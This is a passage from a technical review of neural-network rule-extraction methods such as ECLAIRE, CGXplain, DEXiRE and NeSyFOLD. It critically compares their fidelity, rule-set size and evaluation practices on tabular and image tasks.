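On the larger tasks, ECLAIRE used finer trees than DeepRED* and REM-D. Tree size depends on μ, the minimum number of examples a node needs before C5.0 may split it. On MAGIC, μ was 50 for ECLAIRE but 700 for the other two, because their runs took too long with smaller values. On MiniBooNE, REM-D's μ was about 30 times ECLAIRE's, and on Letters it was 30% of all the examples. Such coarse trees explain much of the two older methods' low fidelity on these tasks, as well as their smaller rule sets on MiniBooNE. The coarse trees are a consequence of the multiplication problem, but they make it hard to say how good the older methods' rules would be with more computing power. The comparison is more even on MB-ER, where all three methods used μ = 5 and ECLAIRE still had 2.4 percentage points more fidelity with a small fraction of the rules.

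The coarse trees also affect the running times. The paper's abstract claims that ECLAIRE uses "orders of magnitude less computational resources". ECLAIRE was 28 times as fast as REM-D on XOR, but only two to six times as fast on four other tasks and about equally fast on MiniBooNE. With the same μ, the speed gap on the large tasks would have been much wider.

### A smaller gain over the black-box baseline

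ECLAIRE's gains over PedC5.0 on real data are much smaller. Its fidelity is 1.7 points higher on MB-ER, 2.0 on MAGIC, 0.5 on MiniBooNE and 0.1 on MB-HIST, but 4.6 points lower on Letters. The differences on MAGIC and MB-ER are about as large as the variation between folds. To get these gains, ECLAIRE uses a little over twice as many rules as PedC5.0 on the two METABRIC tasks, seven times as many on MAGIC and ten times as many on MiniBooNE.

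The METABRIC results are the most favourable to ECLAIRE, because fewer than 50 rules with two or three terms each are still manageable. On MB-HIST, where one class is rare, its AUC is also higher than PedC5.0's (77.4% against 72.5%), although both vary by about four points between folds. On MiniBooNE, a reader would have to read 1,334 more rules to gain half a percentage point of fidelity.

By the same calculation as for TREPAN, ECLAIRE's rules repeat about 60% of the network's mistakes on MAGIC and 64% on MB-ER, compared with 59% and 57% for the rules from PedC5.0. Using the hidden layers hardly changes this share on MAGIC. The MB-ER figures are based on very few mistakes, because the network is wrong on only about 2% of patients.

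The results are also mixed for someone who only wants an accurate, readable model. On both MB-ER and MAGIC, ECLAIRE's rules are three points more accurate than C5.0 trained on the true labels, but they are slightly less accurate on MB-HIST and MiniBooNE.

XOR is the only task on which ECLAIRE beats PedC5.0 by a wide margin. PedC5.0 found no useful test there and returned a single rule with no terms. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who had expected black-box methods to fail on this task, take the result as evidence for using the hidden layers, but some other black-box methods succeed. In *CGXplain*, Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023) ran several on XOR networks of the same design. The rule learner RIPPER also failed, with 53.5% fidelity, but Bayesian Rule Sets reached 91.3% with nine rules, and a version of their own method that ignores the hidden layers reached 92.4% with fewer than four.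 Trieu and Son used no network at all. They trained an ordinary decision tree from the Weka software package on the true labels of data generated in the same way, and it was 84.4% accurate.

PedC5.0's failure is therefore better evidence about C5.0 and its settings than about black-box extraction. The ECLAIRE experiments always used C5.0's winnowing option, which may have contributed because neither of the two relevant features in XOR looks important on its own. The option is off by default in the R version of C5.0 by Quinlan, Kuhn and colleagues. The paper reports no run without winnowing, so its effect is unknown.

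Hemker and colleagues also found that RIPPER beats ECLAIRE on MAGIC, reaching 91.9% fidelity with 152 rules, compared with ECLAIRE's 87.4% with 392 rules. On the two METABRIC tasks, however, RIPPER's fidelity was lower than ECLAIRE's. Comparing ECLAIRE with PedC5.0 isolates the effect of using the hidden layers when C5.0 is the learner, but it doesn't show how ECLAIRE compares with the best black-box method for a given problem.

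### Letters and ECLAIRE*

Letters has 26 classes, so few examples satisfy the premise of any one intermediate rule. C5.0 then has to learn a label that is almost always "false", which decision trees do badly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this is why ECLAIRE performs worse than PedC5.0 on Letters. Giving the rare label more weight helped only slightly.

A variant called ECLAIRE* treats the input layer as one more representation. In the first round, it also learns rules that predict the network's answer from the inputs, as PedC5.0 does, and adds them to the pool. This raises fidelity on Letters from 55.7% to 64.7%, compared with 60.3% for PedC5.0, but increases the number of rules from 468 to 1,842. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the variant eclectic and leave open whether it helps on other tasks.

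None of these rule sets explains the network well. The network is 95% accurate, but even the best rule set disagrees with it on more than a third of the letters. Most of this problem comes from the tree learner, C5.0. When the experimenters replaced it with CART, another standard tree learner, all the figures except those for DeepRED and REM-D rose sharply.

| Method on Letters | Fidelity with C5.0 | Rules with C5.0 | Fidelity with CART | Rules with CART |
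|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 60.3% | 468 | 85.2% | 1,094 |
| ECLAIRE | 55.7% | 1,219 | 85.3% | 3,706 |
| ECLAIRE* | 64.7% | 1,842 | 88.8% | 4,800 |

Changing the learner adds 25 points to the black-box baseline. With CART, ECLAIRE leads that baseline by a tenth of a point, which the paper counts as a win but is well within the variation between folds. ECLAIRE* has a real lead of 3.6 points, with more than four times as many rules. So the hidden layers contain useful information here, but it improves the results only when ECLAIRE combines them with the inputs.

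### Why the number of rules varies less

Shams and colleagues attributed the large differences in REM-D's rule counts to some networks being more interpretable than others, but the standard deviations in the new experiments suggest another cause.

| Rules (mean ± standard deviation) | XOR | MB-ER | MB-HIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRED* | 9,150 ± 16,010 | 4,141 ± 8,023 | 599 ± 355 |
| REM-D | 3,337 ± 6,281 | 1,573 ± 2,936 | 71 ± 50 |
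| ECLAIRE | 87 ± 16 | 48 ± 15 | 30 ± 12 |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that REM-D causes most of the variation. Decision trees are sensitive to their training data, so two folds can give quite different trees for the same term. Substituting rules term by term then multiplies the differences. If the trees in one fold give three rules per term and those in another give five, a premise with three terms becomes 27 rules in the first fold and 125 in the second. ECLAIRE learns the premise as a whole, so a difference between three and five rules is not multiplied.

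This is a good argument, because the variation shrinks when the extractor changes but the type of network stays the same. It doesn't rule out that networks differ in how easy they are to describe, since term-wise substitution would magnify those differences too.

A stable number of rules also doesn't guarantee consistent quality. In the example run that accompanies the software, the five XOR folds give between 76 and 119 rules, with fidelity from 87.5% to 94%. Trieu and Son found much larger variation with a network that had one hidden layer of 128 units, where ECLAIRE's rules were 99.5% accurate in one fold and about 65% accurate in another. With a single hidden layer, ECLAIRE has only one representation to learn from, so it can't offset a bad tree by voting across layers. Hemker and colleagues also report that repeated runs of ECLAIRE on the same network give different rules.

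### Choosing μ, and using less data

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe the need to tune μ separately for each task as a clear limitation. For every method and task, they tried a range of values and reported the rule set that did best on the test examples. Choosing on the test examples makes all the scores somewhat too high and favours methods with more values to choose from. On the METABRIC tasks, they tried 14 values for ECLAIRE and PedC5.0 but only three for REM-D and DeepRED*, which took longer to run. The extra values can't explain the large differences in rule counts, but they could account for a fidelity difference of a fraction of a point.

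The paper recommends values of μ between 0.00001·N and 0.0001·N, but for 1,000 examples even the upper end is a tenth of an example. The range is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own results. On MiniBooNE, runs with μ below 0.0005·N took more than six hours, and in all six tasks the best value for ECLAIRE with C5.0 was at least four times the recommended maximum. A user with a new task would have to search for a good value, preferably on examples not used in the final test.

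There are also ways to reduce the cost of ECLAIRE on large problems. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested three on MiniBooNE besides raising μ:

- Using half of the training examples cut both the extraction time and the number of rules by about half, and lowered fidelity by less than half a point.
- Using only every third hidden layer also halved the time and the number of rules, at a very small cost in fidelity.
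- Dropping the 25% of intermediate rules with the lowest confidence, before the second round of trees, saved time and rules with little loss. A rule's confidence is the share of examples satisfying its premise that belong to the class it predicts.

The first result is far from the theorem's worst case, in which the cubic bound would allow an eightfold saving from halving the data. Together, the results show that many of ECLAIRE's 1,485 rules for this network are redundant. But even half of them would be about five times as many as PedC5.0's 151, and losing half a point of fidelity would eliminate ECLAIRE's lead.

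### The REMIX library

The *REMIX* library contains ECLAIRE, REM-D, REM-T, PedC5.0 and DeepRED*. Its methods for networks need a Keras model and a table of numerical examples. The library uses the R version of C5.0 to build trees, but can use CART or random forests instead. A single setting turns ECLAIRE into ECLAIRE*.

Majority voting is the default, but users can weight the rules by their accuracy or confidence, or use only the rule with the highest confidence. The interface plots the number of rules for each class, the length of the rules and the features they use most. It also draws the whole rule set as one tree, grouping rules that share terms. This makes hundreds of rules easier to search but doesn't reduce their number.

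*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) uses ECLAIRE for agents that learn by trial and error from images. A separate network first extracts the objects in an image, with their positions and features. Rules with thresholds suit these inputs better than raw pixels, because readers can understand a condition on an object's position but rarely one on a single pixel.

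### Rules that skip the layers

ECLAIRE is fast because it treats each hidden layer separately, but as a result its rules don't show how one layer builds on another. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that ECLAIRE extracts rules faster than DeepRED and produces simpler ones, but notes that its rules "do not reveal the topology of the network".

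The small XOR network shows what is missing. Trieu and Son keep the rules between layers, so their program for it describes the whole route to the answer "no", with u and v again standing for the two hidden units:

- IF NOT x1 AND NOT x2 THEN u ≤ 0.223
- IF x1 AND x2 THEN u > 0.746
- IF u ≤ 0.223 THEN v ≤ −0.372
- IF u > 0.746 THEN v ≤ −0.372
- IF v ≤ −0.372 THEN no

A reader can see that the first hidden layer keeps "both off" and "both on" apart and that the second merges them. ECLAIRE's two rules for "no" contain the same conditions on the inputs but don't show where the network combines them. These final rules are enough to work out which inputs lead to "no", but they don't help locate the layer where a mistake arises.

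Keeping the layers also has a drawback, because Trieu and Son's program grows with the size of the network, and they concede that a large program may be difficult to inspect by eye. *Extracting Interpretable Hierarchical Rules from Deep Neural Networks' Latent Space* (2023) presents a middle way called EDICT, which uses a hierarchy of decision trees to find concepts the network has learned. Its abstract reports faster extraction and more interpretable rules than earlier decompositional methods, with competitive accuracy and fidelity.

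## CGXplain and DEXiRE: two later ways to get shorter rules

ECLAIRE's rule sets are much smaller than REM-D's, but they can still contain hundreds of rules, and repeated runs on the same network can produce different rules. Hemker and colleagues designed CGXplain (Column Generation eXplainer) to fix both problems and to make the rules use the same features as the network, which fidelity does not measure. They argue that earlier decompositional extractors don't ensure this match in features (alignment), control the size of the rule set (complexity) or return the same rules each time (stability).

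### Measuring alignment, complexity and stability

Poor alignment can occur when features are related. Suppose two genes are nearly always active together and the network uses only one of them. Rules about the other gene would agree with the network on almost every patient but would name the wrong gene. Hemker and colleagues therefore measure fidelity and also compare two rankings of the features, one for the rules and one for the network. They score the match with rank-biased overlap:

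RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · A_d,

where A_d is the share of features that the top d places of both rankings have in common, and p is between 0 and 1. A smaller p gives more weight to the top places.

Suppose p = 0.5 and the network's ranking is A, B, C. If the rules' ranking is B, A, C, the first-place features differ but the top two contain the same features, so A₁ is 0, every later A_d is 1, and the score is 0.5. If the rules' ranking is A, C, B, the score is 0.875 because the disagreement is lower in the ranking.

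Hemker and colleagues report scores 10–20% higher for CGXplain than for ECLAIRE. But the network's feature ranking is an estimate from LIME and SHAP, two methods that rate how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. *NeuroRule* (2026), which explains networks by evolving rule sets, points out that small changes in LIME's random sampling can change its explanation of the same input. A higher score therefore shows closer agreement with LIME and SHAP, but not necessarily with the network.

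Complexity is the total number of terms in all the rules. To test stability, the experimenters rerun the extractor on the same network and data with different random seeds and check whether the rule sets are identical. CGXplain passes and ECLAIRE fails. The test is strict, since one changed threshold counts as a failure, but any extractor without random steps passes, however arbitrary its choices. In Mayer-Eichberger's example, two rule sets were equally short and exact, and a program that always returned the same one would count as stable. The test also doesn't show whether the rules would stay the same if the network were retrained or some of the examples were replaced.

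### Rule learning with a length budget

CGXplain replaces C5.0 with the rule learner from *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018). This learner treats the choice of a whole rule set as one optimisation problem, instead of growing a tree greedily.

All features must be yes/no, so a numerical feature is first converted into several threshold conditions. Every rule predicts "yes", and an example that satisfies no rule is classified as "no". A rule's complexity is 1 plus its number of terms, and the total complexity may not exceed a limit C. Within that limit, the learner minimises a loss that adds 1 for each "yes" example that satisfies no rule and, for each "no" example, adds the number of rules it satisfies.

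The ten examples from the introduction, where the unit answers "yes" on examples 1 to 4, show the effect of the budget.

| Rule set for "yes" | Cost | "Yes" examples missed | "No" examples covered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | none | 5, 6, 7 | 3 |
| x1 AND x2 | 3 | 4 | none | 1 |
| x1 AND x3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5 | 4 | 2, 3 | none | 2 |
| x1 AND x2; x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5 | 7 | none | none | 0 |

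With a budget of 3, the best choice is x1 AND x2, the same rule that the small tree gave. Raising the budget doesn't help until it reaches 7, which is enough to include both rules in the last row and remove all errors.

Real problems have far too many possible rules to list. Column generation starts with a few and adds others only when they can improve the solution. To make this practical, Dash and colleagues first relax the problem so that it can include a fraction of a rule, which turns it into a linear program. Solving it also gives a price for each "yes" example, which measures how much the loss would fall if that example didn't need to be covered, and a price λ for each unit of budget. The value of adding a new rule is then its reduced cost:

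reduced cost = ("no" examples covered) − (prices of "yes" examples covered) + λ · (cost of the rule).

Suppose C is 7 and the program starts with only the rule x1 AND x2. This rule misses example 4, so example 4 has a price of 1 and the other three have a price of 0. Four units of budget are unused, so λ is also 0. The rule x1 has a reduced cost of 3 − 1 = 2, and x1 AND x3 has a reduced cost of 1 − 1 = 0, so neither would help. The rule x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5 has a reduced cost of 0 − 1 = −1. A negative value means the rule can lower the loss, so the program adds it, and the loss falls to 0. Solving a second optimisation problem, called the pricing problem, finds the rule with the lowest reduced cost without listing every possible rule.

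With a budget of 6, the linear program includes all of the first rule and three quarters of the second, for a loss of 0.25. No other rule lowers this loss. Real rule sets have whole-number losses, so none within this budget can have a loss below 1. The rule x1 AND x2 has a loss of 1, so it is optimal.

Dash and colleagues can get this guarantee only on small problems, with up to about 2,000 examples and a few hundred yes/no features. For larger problems, they set time limits, search for short rules with a heuristic and sample the data. The METABRIC tasks have at least 1,000 numerical features and MAGIC has 19,000 examples, so CGXplain's rule sets for them may not be the best possible.

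### How CGXplain uses the hidden layers

The simpler version, CGX-ped, runs this learner on the inputs and the network's predictions and does not use the hidden layers. Hemker and colleagues also let the user set separate penalties for the number of rules and the number of terms.

CGX-dec starts from the CGX-ped rules and tries to correct them:

1. Mark every training example on which the rules disagree with the network.
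2. For each hidden layer, learn rules that predict these disagreements from the layer's activations.
3. Translate each such rule into conditions on the inputs, by testing many combinations of conditions and keeping the one that matches it best.
4. Add the translated rule only if it raises the rule set's fidelity.

ECLAIRE pools the rules from every layer, but CGX-dec discards those that don't help, so at worst it returns the CGX-ped rules unchanged. If the rule set has the form described above, adding a rule can only change a "no" to a "yes", so it cannot fix an example that the existing rules wrongly label "yes".

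### Results against ECLAIRE

The experiments used four of ECLAIRE's tasks and added FICO, where the task is to predict whether each of 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit will repay. All figures are averages over five folds.

| Measure | XOR | MAGIC | MB-ER | MB-HIST | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, ECLAIRE | 91.4% | 87.4% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 66.5% (as printed) |
| Fidelity, CGX-ped | 92.4% | 90.4% | 93.7% | 89.1% | 91.1% |
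| Fidelity, CGX-dec | 92.4% | 91.5% | 94.7% | 89.6% | 92.4% |
| Rules, ECLAIRE | 87 | 392 | 48 | 30 | 161 |
| Rules, CGX-dec | 3.6 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Terms, ECLAIRE | 263 | 1,513 | 138 | 75 | 298 |
| Terms, CGX-ped | 10 | 12 | 17 | 28 | 10 |
| Terms, CGX-dec | 10 | 12 (as printed) | 22 | 32 | 13 |

CGXplain's rule sets are much shorter than ECLAIRE's, with about the same fidelity or better. The paper claims that they have over 80% fewer terms, which is true on four tasks, but the reduction on MB-HIST is 57%. The paper also says that ECLAIRE needs over 100 times as many rules on MAGIC. ECLAIRE does use over 100 times as many terms there, but only about 53 times as many rules.

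Two entries in the table look wrong. On MAGIC, the table shows CGX-dec adding an average of 2.4 rules to CGX-ped's but no terms, which is impossible unless the added rules are empty. On FICO, it gives ECLAIRE a fidelity of 66.5% and an accuracy of 84.9%, although the network's own accuracy is only just over 70% and no CGXplain variant exceeds 72%. The table probably swaps ECLAIRE's two figures, and it seems to do the same for C5.0. If so, CGX-dec's lead over ECLAIRE in fidelity on FICO is 7.5 points rather than 26.

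Most of the reduction in length comes from the new learner, because CGX-ped achieves it without using the hidden layers. Using them adds 0 to 1.3 points of fidelity. Hemker and colleagues conclude that hidden layers help most on difficult tasks, since the gain is largest on FICO and zero on XOR. This trend is based on five tasks, and the half-point gain on MB-HIST is much smaller than the variation between folds.

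Someone who only needs a short and accurate model may not need the network. The same learner trained directly on the true labels is within two percentage points of CGX-dec's accuracy on every task except XOR, where it reaches 81.1% and CGX-dec reaches 96.7%. On MB-HIST it is slightly more accurate than CGX-dec (91.1% compared with 90.2%), but labelling every patient "IDC" is slightly more accurate than both, at 91.3%.

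### DEXiRE: turning the hidden layers into yes/no values

In *Integration of local and global features explanation with global rules extraction*, Contreras, Schumacher and Calvaresi (2022) make similar complaints about ECLAIRE, citing its complex rule sets and its dependence on the network's architecture. Their first remedy was to rank the inputs, remove the less important ones, retrain the network and then run ECLAIRE. Later that year, their group presented its own extractor, DEXiRE (Deep Explanations and Rule Extraction), which simplifies the hidden layers instead.

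DEXiRE copies the trained network and replaces every hidden activation in the copy with 1 or −1. It then trains the copy further to recover accuracy. For each class, it finds the units that most often take a particular value, and ignores those with the same value for every example. For instance, in a network that detects forged banknotes, one unit in the second hidden layer is 1 for one class and −1 for the other.

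DEXiRE next writes Boolean rules for the selected units in each hidden layer and learns separate rules that link the inputs to the first hidden layer. For two-class problems, these input rules use one learned threshold per feature. For problems with more classes, they come from a decision tree. DEXiRE then merges all the rules by substituting backward to the inputs. To keep the result short, it drops rules with low coverage, meaning those that only a small share of a class's examples satisfy.

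The developers compared DEXiRE with ECLAIRE on six small public datasets, the largest with 1,797 examples.

| Dataset | Classes | Fidelity, ECLAIRE | Fidelity, DEXiRE | Terms, ECLAIRE | Terms, DEXiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 2 | 93% | 90% | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Banknotes | 2 | 95% | 95% | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Diabetes | 2 | 86% | 90% | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 81% | 79% | 81.0 | 44.8 |
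| Iris flowers | 3 | 89% | 95% | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Wine | 3 | 84% | 87% | 3.2 | 4.0 |

DEXiRE's rule sets are shorter on four datasets, and neither method is consistently more faithful to the network. Elsewhere, DEXiRE's developers report its fidelity on the iris data as 90%. ECLAIRE's rule sets were already short on most of these problems, so there was far less room to shorten them than on MAGIC.

The digits result in the table uses a coverage threshold of 25%. With the default of 60%, the rule set shrinks to 37.6 terms, but fidelity falls to 43%. People write the same digit in different ways, so a class may need several rules that each apply to a minority of its examples, and a high threshold would delete them. The developers claim "up to 74% fewer terms" than ECLAIRE. This figure seems to come from the run with 43% fidelity, and to divide the difference by the average of the two lengths. Dividing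 by ECLAIRE's length, as is usual, gives 54%.

### What binary activations lose

Reducing an activation to a yes/no value can lose information that helps separate the classes, as in the small XOR network from the ECLAIRE section. A tree could separate that network's classes with two thresholds on the first-layer unit u. But all four activations of u are positive, so DEXiRE would convert each to 1, and u would no longer distinguish any inputs. The second-layer unit v would become 1 for one of the "yes" inputs and −1 for the other three inputs.

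Further training can restore the lost information, but only by changing the weights, so the rules and activation patterns then describe the copy, much as González and colleagues' rules described a retrained network. DEXiRE's fidelity figures compare the rules' answers with the original network's, so they include the effect on the output. They don't show whether the original reaches those answers through the same hidden units, which matters to someone trying to find the source of a mistake.

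### Rules that depend on one another

The final rules from CGXplain and DEXiRE contain only conditions on the inputs. *Extracting Interpretable Hierarchical Rules from Deep Neural Networks' Latent Space* presents EDICT (Extracting Deep Interpretable Concepts using Trees), a Fraunhofer system that organises rules in a hierarchy to make them shorter. Its decision trees describe concepts found in the hidden layers, and later rules can refer to a concept instead of repeating its definition. The potential reduction is large for functions such as eight-input XOR, where a flat rule set is far longer than a layered program.

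*NN2Rules* (2022) extracts a rule list, in which each rule applies only if no rule above it does. This also saves terms, because each rule implicitly includes the negation of all the earlier ones. But a reader has to keep those negations in mind, and Dash and colleagues warn that the complexity measures for lists, trees and unordered rule sets are not directly comparable. A list or hierarchy with fewer terms is therefore not necessarily simpler than one of CGXplain's rule sets.

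### Newer extractors for tabular data

*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) introduces NeuroLogic, which distils the network into activation patterns, decodes these into logic rules about hidden units, and then grounds the rules in the inputs. The paper compares NeuroLogic with C5.0, ECLAIRE and CGXplain on XOR, MAGIC and the two METABRIC tasks. It reports an average of 2.7 terms per rule for NeuroLogic and 27.8 for CGXplain, but 27.8 is the total number of terms in CGX-ped's rule set for MB-HIST, which has about five rules. The comparable figure is 5.3 terms per rule, so NeuroLogic's rules are about half as long.

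*XNNTab* (2025) builds readability into the network. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that re-expresses hidden activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A rule averaging 2.4 terms describes each feature, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the features. To follow a typical prediction, a reader still has to inspect 19 rules on one dataset, but only three on another. The method can't explain an ordinary network that has already been trained.

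Trieu and Son's 2026 test is the most direct recent comparison of extractors. On their XOR data, their program was 94% accurate for two networks with 128 hidden units, whose own accuracies were 96.3% and 95.2%. Its lowest accuracy across the five designs was 92.6%, for a network with 32 hidden units. This is a strong result on one artificial problem, but it is little evidence of how the program would perform on data such as METABRIC.

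### Who has rerun these systems?

Trieu and Son ran ECLAIRE, REM-D and DeepRED side by side, and DEXiRE's developers also ran ECLAIRE. Both groups are independent of the ECLAIRE team, but each was testing its own method. CGXplain's comparison is not independent, because Shams and Jamnik co-wrote both the CGXplain and ECLAIRE papers.

It may not be a full rerun either. On all four shared tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity in the CGXplain paper matches the figure Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues published earlier, to a tenth of a percentage point. Hemker and colleagues write that they ran every baseline, but they also describe training their own networks with new settings and random starting weights, which would make four exact matches very unlikely. If they took these figures from the earlier paper, the two extractors were applied to different networks. Fidelity differences of about a point would then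 mean little, but different networks would not explain a gap as large as the one on MAGIC, between 1,513 terms and about a dozen.

No group without a competing method appears to have tested ECLAIRE, CGXplain and DEXiRE together on the same trained networks.

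## Logic programs from image networks and rules from transformers

Most of the extractors described so far worked on tables, where a column such as income or tumour size means something by itself, but a single pixel in an image does not. The condition "the pixel in row 10, column 14 is above 0.5" may be true for a handwritten 7 and false for the same 7 moved two pixels to the left, and a bed can appear almost anywhere in a photograph. Text has the same problem, because a phrase can begin at any position and the meaning of one word depends on the others. Short rules about images or text therefore need conditions on features that the network computes internally, and someone has to name those features.

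Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image networks of the 2010s, slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the whole image, so each filter responds to its pattern wherever it occurs. Each filter's output, called a feature map, records how strongly the filter responded at each location. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says this modular structure makes CNNs better suited to rule extraction than transformers, the networks behind language models.

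### From filters to rules with exceptions

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, keep a trained CNN up to its last convolutional layer and replace everything after it with a logic program. Their network is VGG16, which has 512 filters in that layer and about 138 million weights in its standard form. The method has four steps:

1. Run all training images through the CNN and reduce each feature map to one number, its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values).
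2. Give each filter a threshold of 0.6 times its mean norm plus 0.7 times the standard deviation, and call the filter active in an image if its norm is above the threshold.
3. Pass the resulting table of ones and zeros to FOLD-SE-M, a program that learns rules with exceptions.
4. Name every filter that appears in the rules.

For example, if a filter has norms of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four images, the mean is 5, the standard deviation is 2.24 and the threshold is 4.57. The filter is active in the last two images.

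FOLD-SE-M starts with a rule that is usually right and then learns when it fails. Suppose a cabinet filter is active in 90 of 100 kitchens and 30 of 100 bathrooms. If the user allows one wrong case for every two right ones, the learner can accept "IF cabinet THEN kitchen" as a default. It then looks for a condition that picks out the 30 bathrooms and leaves the 90 kitchens alone. If a toilet filter does this, the result is:

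- IF cabinet AND NOT ab1 THEN kitchen
- IF toilet THEN ab1

Here "ab" is short for "abnormal". Exceptions can have their own exceptions.

Padalkar and colleagues name each filter using ADE20K, a collection of images in which people have labelled the object each pixel belongs to. They take the ten images with the highest norm for the filter, keep only the regions where it responded, and calculate how much of those regions each object fills. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, a margin of 0.1 keeps the first two and gives the name "cabinets1_door1". The score favours large objects, so a filter that detects lamps could be named after the wall behind them.

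### A program for three kinds of room

This program comes from a 2023 workshop paper, also called *NeSyFOLD*, by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta. It classifies images as kitchens, bedrooms or bathrooms, using the first rule that matches. "Fixtures" stands here for the filter named "countertop1_toilet1_sink1" in the program.

- IF cabinet1 AND NOT ab1 AND NOT ab2 AND NOT ab3 THEN kitchen
- IF bed1 THEN bedroom
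- IF fixtures THEN bathroom
- IF NOT cabinet3 AND NOT fixtures AND bathtub1 THEN bathroom
- IF bed2 AND NOT mirror1_countertop2 THEN bedroom
- IF cabinet7 THEN kitchen
- IF NOT cabinet4 AND NOT cabinet8 THEN ab1
- IF NOT cabinet2 AND bed1 THEN ab2
- IF NOT cabinet6 AND fixtures AND NOT cabinet5 THEN ab3

The program has nine rules with 19 terms and classifies 80% of the test images correctly. In the first rule, a bed counts as an exception only if cabinet2 is off. If cabinet1, cabinet2 and cabinet4 are active and the fixtures filter is off, the program outputs "kitchen" even when bed1 is also active. Padalkar and colleagues paraphrase the rule as "has cabinets and no countertop-toilet-sink combination and no bed", which leaves out the cabinet2 condition.

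Eight of the program's 13 filters are named "cabinet". They evidently respond to different things, since the program needs all eight, but the shared name doesn't show how they differ.

### What the program loses

The 2024 paper tested NeSyFOLD on photographs of rooms and roads and on German traffic signs. The table also includes ERIC, an earlier extractor from Fujitsu, and a variant of NeSyFOLD that first retrains the CNN with Elite BackProp, which makes each class depend on a few strongly active filters.

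| Measure | 2 rooms | 3 rooms | 5 rooms | 10 rooms | 3 road scenes | 43 traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN accuracy | 97% | 94% | 85% | 70% | 96% | 98% |
| NeSyFOLD accuracy | 92% | 84% | 64% | 42% | 92% | 75% |
| NeSyFOLD fidelity | 93% | 85% | 67% | 46% | 94% | 75% |
| NeSyFOLD terms | 28 | 49 | 131 | 131 | 26 | 418 |
| Fidelity after retraining | 93% | 87% | 70% | 49% | 92% | 85% |
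| Terms after retraining | 12 | 16 | 30 | 65 | 7 | 99 |
| ERIC accuracy | 89% | 81% | 63% | 36% | 90% | 73% |
| ERIC terms | 52 | 118 | 171 | 208 | 127 | 626 |

With two or three classes, the programs are short and fairly faithful. With five types of room, the program disagrees with the network on a third of the images. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to the information lost when more filters become yes/no values. They attribute the poor result on ten types of room partly to images with few distinct edges. But unclear images can't be the main cause, because the program also disagrees with the CNN on a quarter of traffic signs, which have sharp edges and which the CNN classifies with 98% accuracy.

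The later paper's accuracy on ten rooms also depended on learning the rules only from the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident. In the workshop paper, accuracy on this task was 20%, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

Retraining makes the programs much shorter with little or no loss of fidelity, but the rules then describe the retrained network, as with González and colleagues' method. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (2025), Padalkar, Lee and colleagues push the filters towards yes/no values during training. They report rule sets 53% smaller on average and 9% more accurate than those of earlier methods, though still 3% less accurate than the CNN.

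Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi's *ERIC* (2020) works much like NeSyFOLD. They use each filter's mean norm as its threshold, learn rules with trees similar to C4.5's, and name the filters by hand. Their 25 rules for desert roads, forest roads and streets use only 33 of the 512 filters. One rule is IF crowd AND NOT grass THEN street, which makes sense only for a network trained on no other kinds of place. They also chain rules through several convolutional layers, but, as with DeepRED, the program grows exponentially with each added layer, and accuracy falls.

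NeSyFOLD's programs are clearly shorter than ERIC's, but NeSyFOLD's lead in accuracy is less certain. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues took its figures from earlier papers, and their own CNNs were more accurate than ERIC's. On the three road scenes in the table, both programs are about four points less accurate than their networks. On desert roads, driveways and highways, the gap is ten points for NeSyFOLD and nine for ERIC.

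### Do the names fit the filters?

A program like the one for rooms explains the network only if the filter labeled "bed" detects beds. The program's accuracy can't show whether it does, because the program runs on filter activations and gives the same answers whatever the filters are called. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) warns that related systems often predict accurately with internal concepts that mix unrelated things.

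Padalkar and colleagues checked the filters' names by hand. For test images that the program had classified correctly, they looked at the active filters in the rule that had fired. A name passed if at least one of its concepts was visible in the region where the filter responded. More names passed with a wider margin, but a wider margin also produces longer names, which pass more easily.

This check covers only active filters, but half of the filter conditions in the room program are negated. "NOT bed" is a fair description only if the filter responds to nearly every bed. ERIC provides a counterexample in a rule that predicts a desert road when three tree filters are off and a grass filter is on. The rule misclassified a photograph of a forest road with visible trees, and Townsend and colleagues suggest that there were too few trees to activate the filters. The CNN made the same mistake,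 so the rule was faithful to the network, but its wording ("no trees") was false for this photograph.

The workshop paper tests the filter names more independently. Padalkar and colleagues trained a CNN on images of deserts, highways and lakes, then used its "sand" and "water" filters in a new handwritten rule: IF sand AND water THEN beach. The rule recognised 690 of 1,000 beach photographs, though the network had never trained on beaches. This is evidence that the two names are roughly right. But the test used only beach images, so it doesn't show how often the rule would call a lake or a desert a beach.

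Some filters may have no good name. Townsend and colleagues named one "grey" and another "TreesMisc", though the ten images that activated the second most strongly had little in common beyond something in the middle of the picture. Naming a filter from only ten images is also a weakness, since it can be active to a lesser degree in thousands of others. A better test would count how often each filter is active with and without the object it is named after, and ADE20K already has the object annotations this requires.

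Output units are easier to name when they have few possible meanings. In *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), a small CNN reads a three-by-three board and has three output units per square. The researchers only had to check which unit responded to X, which to O and which to a blank.

### Which layers have short rules

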